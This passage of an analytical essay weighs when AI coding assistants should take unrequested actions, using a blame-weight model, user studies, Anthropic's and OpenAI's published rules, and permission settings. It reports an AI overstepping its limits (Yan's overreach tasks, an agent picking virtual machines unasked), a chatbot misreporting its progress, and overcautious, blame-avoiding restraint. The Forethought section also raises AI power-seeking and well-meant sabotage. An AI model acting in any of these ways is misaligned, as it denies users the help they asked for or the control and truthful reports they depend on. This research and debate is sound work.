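Some agents also lost trust by asking when the user had already told them to go ahead. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". The agents' work was correct, so the study didn't test how people react when an unrequested action does harm.

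Trust in real tools can also decline with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) studied students who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. After immediate use, 49.3% reported more trust and 16.9% reported less. After extended use, 39.4% reported more and 36.6% reported less. The students may have discovered how often the suggestions were wrong, in which case losing some trust was reasonable.

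### A model of repeated use

A simple model shows when the risk of losing a user outweighs the benefit of acting. Suppose the help a developer requests is worth 30 minutes in each period, such as a week. Each period also brings one bug like the second one, so fixing it unasked adds a benefit of 42 minutes on average. After each period, the developer still needs an assistant with probability 0.99. One unrequested fix in ten does harm, and after each harmful fix the developer stops using the assistant for good with probability q.

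An assistant that says nothing about these bugs provides 30 minutes in each period for as long as the developer needs it. In total, this is worth

30 / (1 − 0.99) = 3,000 minutes.

An assistant that fixes them provides 72 minutes in each period, but the developer may leave sooner. Its total value is

72 / [1 − 0.99(1 − 0.1q)].

| Chance of quitting after a harmful fix (q) | Average number of periods of use | Total value of acting | Equivalent λ |
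|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7,200 minutes | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 4,820 minutes | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 3,620 minutes | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 34 | 2,420 minutes | 6.0 |

The policies break even when q, the probability that the developer quits, is about 0.14. Below that, acting is worth more than the 3,000 minutes from holding back.

The last column expresses the risk of quitting as a blame weight, λ. A developer who quits after a harmful fix gives up 2,970 minutes of requested help in later periods. At q = 0.1, each harmful fix therefore loses an average of 297 minutes of future help as well as the 120 minutes spent undoing it. The total is 417 minutes, about 3.5 times 120, so λ is about 3.5. At q = 0.2, λ is about 6. At the break-even point it is 4.5, the weight above which the assistant leaves the second bug alone.

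A benefit-calibrated assistant that looks far enough ahead can therefore have good reason to behave as if λ were 6. This holds whether or not the developer's anger is fair, because a developer who quits because of outcome bias loses as much help as one who quits for a good reason.

The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes:

- If checking, explaining and lost control reduce the value of each fix from 42 minutes to 15, it falls to about 0.05.
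- If requested help is worth 300 minutes a period instead of 30, it falls to about 0.014. An assistant that the developer relies on heavily has more to lose by taking risks on small extras.
- If only one fix in twenty does harm, it rises to about 0.34, because failures are rarer and the average fix saves more time.

### What a user loses by leaving

The model's most important assumption is that a developer who quits gets nothing afterwards. In practice, they could use another assistant. If that assistant is worth 20 minutes a period, the break-even point rises from 0.14 to 0.42. If it is worth 26 minutes or more, the developer gains from an assistant that acts, even if every harmful fix makes them leave.

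A developer might also respond less drastically, by turning off unrequested fixes and keeping the rest of the help. Acting would then be worth about 3,390 minutes even if the developer always did this after the first harmful fix. Or they might stop trusting the assistant with just one kind of task. Pochampally and colleagues found that students' trust in the same agent varied by task and was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, when the agent sent an email. Trust did not drop similarly for a task that had higher stakes but a result students could check.

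The company that makes the assistant has more to lose than the user does when the user leaves. Suppose it charges a fixed price per period. At q = 0.1, acting gives the developer about 620 more minutes of value than holding back, but the developer stays for an average of 50 periods instead of 100. The company then earns half as much from the developer on average, even though the developer benefits. It might recover some of this income if a more helpful assistant attracts new customers, and a company that charges by usage could even profit from unnecessary actions. So a company's interest in keeping users is a poor guide to how much initiative those users should want.

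### Do users quit, and does their blame soften?

None of these studies measures q for unrequested actions, but some people tolerate serious failures. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Among those who felt that AI made them more capable, even errors with real consequences did not much change how they used it. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot.

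Another participant, who got a false figure when asking for investment advice, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". People can evidently keep using a tool they don't trust, so a fall in trust ratings doesn't by itself imply a high q.

However, Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, so the study would not have included anyone who had quit after a bad failure. The chatbots had also failed to do what people asked, which may anger people less than an agent changing something without permission.

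People may also blame an AI less as they learn what to expect from it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust seemed to depend on transparency and consistency as well as performance.

Softening could reverse the model's recommendation. Suppose q is 0.2 for the first harmful fix but 0.05 for later ones if the developer stays. Acting is then worth about 4,160 minutes, compared with 2,420 if q stays at 0.2. An assistant designed around new users' reactions could therefore be too cautious for experienced ones. But reactions may not soften, since more of the Copilot students lost trust after extended use.

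### Does asking drive users away?

An assistant can also lose users by asking too often. Asking about a bug like the second one is worth 48 minutes on average if the developer answers well, so an assistant that always asks provides 78 minutes a period. At q = 0.1, always asking is better than acting unless the questions drive away more than about 1.2% of users per period. That percentage is small, but the loss recurs every period, whereas only one unrequested fix in ten does harm.

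People seem more forgiving of needless questions than of unwanted actions. Oh and colleagues asked participants to choose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that followed those wishes but did imperfect work. When the user wanted to approve each action, participants chose the imperfect agent, which asked first, in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated everything, they chose the imperfect agent, which acted without asking, in only 15.0%, so they were usually willing to accept unnecessary questions to get better work.

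A more likely problem is that users keep the assistant but stop reading its questions. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. For a developer who approves everything unread, asking about the second bug is worth only 36 minutes, less than acting unasked. The assistant may also conclude from those approvals that the developer likes its fixes.

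People may like automatic help when they have agreed to its terms. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding puzzles with an AI. In one condition, participants pressed a button whenever they wanted help. In the other, they chose beforehand how long they could be inactive before the AI made some moves for them. They did about equally well in both, but viewed the AI more positively when it stepped in automatically. This is evidence that people don't always want to have to ask for help. Because participants set the timing themselves, it isn't evidence that people welcome actions they never agreed to.

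### Can deferring to a mistake make it last?

An assistant that always defers to mistaken blame may prevent the user from discovering the mistake. A developer who is unsure how careful the assistant is may need about six good fixes to regain confidence after a bad one, but an assistant that stops after its first failure never provides them. A developer who ignores the losses caused by an assistant's silence won't learn about them from a silent assistant. Slovic described this kind of lasting distrust, but no study seems to have tested whether an assistant's restraint strengthens omission bias.

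The assistant can give the developer this evidence without changing the program, by testing fixes in a separate copy and reporting each month how many would have worked.

That only works if the developer can judge the evidence, and heavy use of AI may weaken this ability. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites research in which AI support improved people's performance but made them worse at judging their own accuracy. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents helped students complete tasks at first but left them understanding the code less well. If the same happens to professional developers over months of unrequested fixes, they could become less able to recognise a bad fix, whether the assistant asks before making it or reports it afterwards.

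## What do developers' rules and users' settings decide in advance?

Deciding in advance how much initiative an assistant should take seems to let it follow people's judgment without being swayed by their anger at a particular failure. If a developer decides in March how an assistant should treat bugs that nobody mentioned, a fix that fails in June can't have influenced that decision. AI companies choose first, when they train in default behaviour, and users can then adjust some of it.

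### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how it wants them to behave. The constitution includes almost the same example as the second bug. It says that a user who asks for one fix presumably cares about the whole program, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any other bugs it finds. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to do it the user's way. The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what someone has asked it to do.

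This restraint resembles a blame-calibrated policy, but the reasons are different. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that the risk of too much caution is as real to Anthropic as the risk of harm. They also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. An assistant trained to avoid blame for failed fixes could learn the same priority.

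The constitution is therefore closer to a benefit-calibrated policy that counts the user's interest in control. Under either, Claude should ask about the second bug when the developer is at their desk, because asking is worth 48 minutes on average and acting unasked is worth 42. The words "not necessarily" leave open what Claude should do if the developer is asleep and the program goes out at six. Anthropic doesn't quantify the higher standard for uninstructed behaviour, which might mean a blame weight (λ) above 1, a fixed penalty (k) for any unrequested action, or a demand for better evidence.

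### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers two ways initiative can go wrong. First, an assistant may misunderstand the task, for example by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants it to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Second, the assistant may understand the task but carry it out badly. To limit the damage, it should control side effects, stay within bounds and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

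Either policy could justify this advice. A question is worth asking whenever the answer might change what the assistant does, and side effects can be losses at any λ. Two other parts of the document lean towards the blame policy. First, the model should default to inaction when two of the document's most basic rules conflict. But those rules mostly prohibit things like contributing to catastrophes, so this default has little bearing on stray bugs. Second, one of OpenAI's three stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, so blame directed at the company counts as a reason in its own right.

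OpenAI says it sets defaults because working out every answer from general principles would be impractical for the model and would make its behaviour harder to predict. Users can override many defaults, some only by saying so and others through context. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. If the default for handling bugs outside the request works the same way, a developer who has welcomed ten unrequested fixes may already have changed it.

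Both documents can change. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a living document. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution in important ways, though it doesn't appear to have replaced the January version.

Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as described, so a published default is better evidence of what a company intends than of what its assistant will do. For example, OpenAI had already published its advice about clarifying questions when GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find three virtual machines and picked three others without asking.

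### Acting for people other than the user

Both companies justify initiative mainly by its benefit to the user. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI should also sometimes act to benefit society, even if this makes it slightly less helpful to the user. It compares this to a lorry driver who stops at a car crash although it will delay his journey. Forethought thinks the benefits of many such actions could together be enormous as AI takes on more of the world's work.

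One objection is that companies could use "good citizenship" to spread their own values or protect their own interests. Forethought answers that these drives should be uncontroversial and public. It suggests asking what users would want if they could choose how AI behaves in every situation, including when other people are using it. This choice, also made in advance, might differ from a user's reaction at the time. A developer who resents being told that their own program leaks customers' addresses may still want other companies' assistants to give that warning.

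Another objection is that an AI that cares about good outcomes might seek power to bring them about. Forethought would therefore train AIs to have narrow habits, such as flagging large risks, and give human control and rules against deception priority over those habits. It accepts that narrow habits may not activate in unforeseen situations. It also accepts that good intentions could make misbehaviour harder to recognise, since an AI caught sabotaging research might have believed the research was dangerous. It suggests leaving these drives out of some of the systems that AI companies use internally, where the danger is greatest.

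Forethought's examples from professional work are milder than its conclusion. A contractor flags a safety flaw, a city planner raises the risk of flooding, and a financial adviser mentions the option of leaving money to charity. Each of them then lets someone else decide. Anthropic already asks Claude to do the same with the second bug. The examples are a good argument for telling the developer about a bug that could hurt customers, but a much weaker one for changing the code.

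### Rules that users write

Users can also set their own limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether this protects them. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

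People in one group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. People in the third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approves every action | Model screens first | Writes own rules |
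|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the screening model, but that difference was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

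Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so reckless rules weren't the main cause. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to users during the day, and users approved them.

It isn't clear why they approved so many requests. People who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so those who did receive requests may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't fully explain it, because the group let through more overreach even counting the actions that "never" blocked. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that someone had already checked. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

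Not every approval is a mistake, either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Among people who were asked to approve each action separately, 30 of 34 allowed the call. They may have thought it was a good idea.

People's judgments also changed, which is a harder problem. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an agent to handle various actions. In 56 cases, someone who had said "never" to an overreaching action later received a request to approve it, because they had set the category to "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants were calmer when they gave the earlier answer but had more detail about the action when they gave the later one, and it isn't obvious which answer the agent should trust.

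### Levels of autonomy

People don't seem to want the same level of initiative for every task, so a single setting from "cautious" to "independent" would be simpler but may not suit them. Students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues strongly wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor. They rated that wish only 2.40 out of 5 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had classed that task as higher-stakes. The students could check the file before submitting it but couldn't recall an email once it was sent. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the study whether irreversibility or having an audience mattered more.

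Pochampally and colleagues suggest separate settings for each kind of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. However, the students felt what the researchers call delegation regret about actions they hadn't previewed, which suggests that permission given in advance may not feel like permission later. One student had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

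The student had agreed to an email before seeing it. A developer who turns on "fix other bugs" likewise agrees to a kind of change without knowing which changes the assistant will make.

Telling people afterwards helps, but the assistant may not do it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without mentioning it. One complained specifically about not being told.

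### Predicting what users would allow

Writing rules takes effort, so an assistant could learn them instead. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether they would let an agent share particular information with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. They tried to predict each person's decisions from that person's other answers and those of similar people.

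Their best model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only the 25.9% of cases in which it was most confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's past decisions and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier requests.

A program that always predicted "yes" would have done slightly better than the model did without a history, because people allowed sharing in about 69% of the decisions used for the test. The test also left out every case where someone wanted the agent to ask again next time, so the model was predicting the decisions that people were most willing to settle in advance. Across the study, people gave a firm "always" or "never" only about 45% of the time.

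Whether 85% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. When the model predicted that someone would share, it was wrong about 7% of the time. Suppose an assistant could predict permission for code changes equally well, and a question takes 6 minutes of the developer's attention. Guessing is then better than asking if wrongly assuming permission sets the developer back less than about 83 minutes. That might be true of a small edit they can undo, but not of a deleted archive. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce a user's omission bias along with their real preferences.

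### Do assistants follow the rules?

A setting is useful only if the assistant applies it while working. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios twice, once as questions about a proposed action and once as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. An assistant's judgment of an action may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will take it, although the tasks also differed from the questions in other ways, such as requiring the models to come up with the action themselves.

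Vague guidance makes an assistant's choices less reliable. Changing how the question was presented, without changing the decision, shifted how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. But when a written rule settled the matter, the three models tested were right at least 97% of the time, and their only errors were six unnecessary questions. An assistant is therefore much more likely to follow "never change files in the payments folder" than "be careful with important files".

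A standing permission works like an automatic "yes", and some questions need a different answer. When Pochampally replied to models' questions with a fixed approval, 97.5% of simple requests for permission led to the action, but only a third of questions about timing did. A "yes" doesn't settle, for example, whether an assistant should apply the fix before or after the six o'clock release.

### Which biases survive

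Choosing a setting in advance avoids outcome bias because there is no outcome yet, but the bias can return when users revise the setting. A developer who switches from "allow" to "never" an hour after a bad fix is judging the policy by one result. The assistant could apply the stricter setting at once, then show the developer the full record a week later and ask whether to keep the new setting.

People can show omission bias before they know the outcome. The reluctant parents in the vaccination experiments were deciding before anyone fell ill. The same bias could lead a developer to choose a λ of 6, even when deciding calmly. Choosing in advance probably reduces the problem, though, because people distinguish less between acts and omissions when they make decisions than when they assign blame. Showing users on the settings page what they can expect to lose from silence, as well as from failed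 fixes, may reduce it further.

Default settings add another bias. If "ask" is already selected, leaving it there is an omission and changing it is an act. Someone with omission bias would blame themselves more for a loss after switching to "allow" than for an equal loss after keeping "ask", so they may keep whatever the company chose. The company might then conclude that most users like to be asked. To check, it could give some new users "ask" as the default, give others "allow", and require a third group to choose. If most people in the first two groups keep the default, the company can infer little from their settings about what they want.

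An option's position may also matter. Yan points out that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise when it sits between "allow" and "never", even though it decides nothing in advance. In the experiment, every request to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, but participants had no way of knowing that every request would be overreach, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

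### Why announced behaviour helps

Whether or not anyone is biased, advance rules also help people plan around an assistant by letting them know what it will do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves a version of this for an AI designed to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want.

They measure one person's power in three steps. For each possible goal g, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person achieves it, reduced a little for delay. They raise each C(g) to a power above 1, which favours goals the person can reach reliably, and suggest 2 as a natural choice. They then add up the results and take the logarithm:

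power = log₂ Σ C(g)².

Suppose a developer might want tonight's release to contain either exactly the code they tested or that code with every extra bug fixed. If they know what the assistant will do overnight, they can arrange either one for certain, and their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If they don't know, and so plan wrongly one time in five whichever version they want, their power falls to log₂(0.64 + 0.64), or about 0.36 bits, even though the assistant is just as capable.

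In the proof, the person thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. The AI can work out which plan would be best if it made no promises. Heitzig and Potham show that if the AI commits to that plan at the start, the person never has less power and usually has more, because they can choose their own actions to fit the plan.

The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, a promise the AI can't break, and a plan that covers every situation in the AI's model of the world. Real assistants don't meet the last two assumptions. A company can replace the model next month, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to rewrite their rules. The argument also doesn't support one policy over the other, because users can easily plan around an assistant that reliably fixes bugs when p is above a threshold, whether that threshold is 0.67 or 0.92.

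The same paper gives a reason for an AI to ask for confirmation of orders. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By the paper's formula, the person's score for achieving what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. This assumes that each answer is a fresh check, but a developer who approves everything without reading it will approve the same mistake again.

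### Settings for the second bug

To tell an assistant what to do about bugs like the second one, a developer would have to make several decisions:

| Decision | Example of a setting |
|---|---|
| How much a certain fix must save before the assistant makes it unasked (k) | 15 minutes |
| How heavily to count a failed fix (λ) | 2 |
| What always needs approval | Deleting data, running code on live records, contacting anyone |
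| What to do when the developer is away | Make the fix as a separate change and leave a note |
| When the permission ends | When the program gets its first customers |

With the first two settings, the assistant makes the second fix if p is above 0.85, so at 0.9 it goes ahead. Few people would want to fill in a value for λ, but a simpler setting such as "act when you're 85% sure" ignores the stakes. If a bad fix would lose 20 hours instead of two, the threshold at the same weights is 0.98. Acting at 0.9 would then lose the developer 66 minutes on average, before counting extra checking and lost control. All of these settings also rely on the assistant's estimate of p, which the developer can't easily check.

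If users are told about a change and can easily undo it, the developer often doesn't have to decide how much worse it is to cause a loss than to allow one. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option to undo the action afterwards. Suppose a clear note and a single undo command cut the loss from a bad fix from 120 minutes to 30. Even at a λ of 6, the fix is then worth 54 − 18 = 36 minutes, and the two policies agree.

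Undo works only if someone notices the problem in time. If a countdown runs out at three in the morning, a sleeping developer can't intervene, and reversing the code at eight doesn't restore orders that customers lost at six. Offering the fix and waiting also has a drawback, because people can find an offer of help as threatening as finished help.

For a setting to work, the assistant must also recognise which actions it covers. Yan built software that uses the descriptions of agents' tools to sort them into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The software let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

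Suppose the developer wrote "leave everything else alone" to keep the change small and easy to review, but the assistant sees that the second bug is deleting customers' orders as they arrive. The instruction covers this bug, but the developer probably wasn't thinking of anything like it. Without touching the code it was told to leave alone, the assistant can message the developer, try a colleague who has authority over the program, and hold back its own change so that it doesn't make matters worse. If the developer still says no, fixing the bug for the developer's own good would be paternalistic, and the remaining argument for fixing it would be about the customers.

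If nobody replies, the assistant needs a fallback that someone chose in advance. A company could tell it to do nothing outside its instructions, or to take the smallest reversible step that stops the damage, such as pausing new orders. Pausing could lose an afternoon's sales if the assistant has misread the problem, but doing nothing about a real problem could lose every order until morning.
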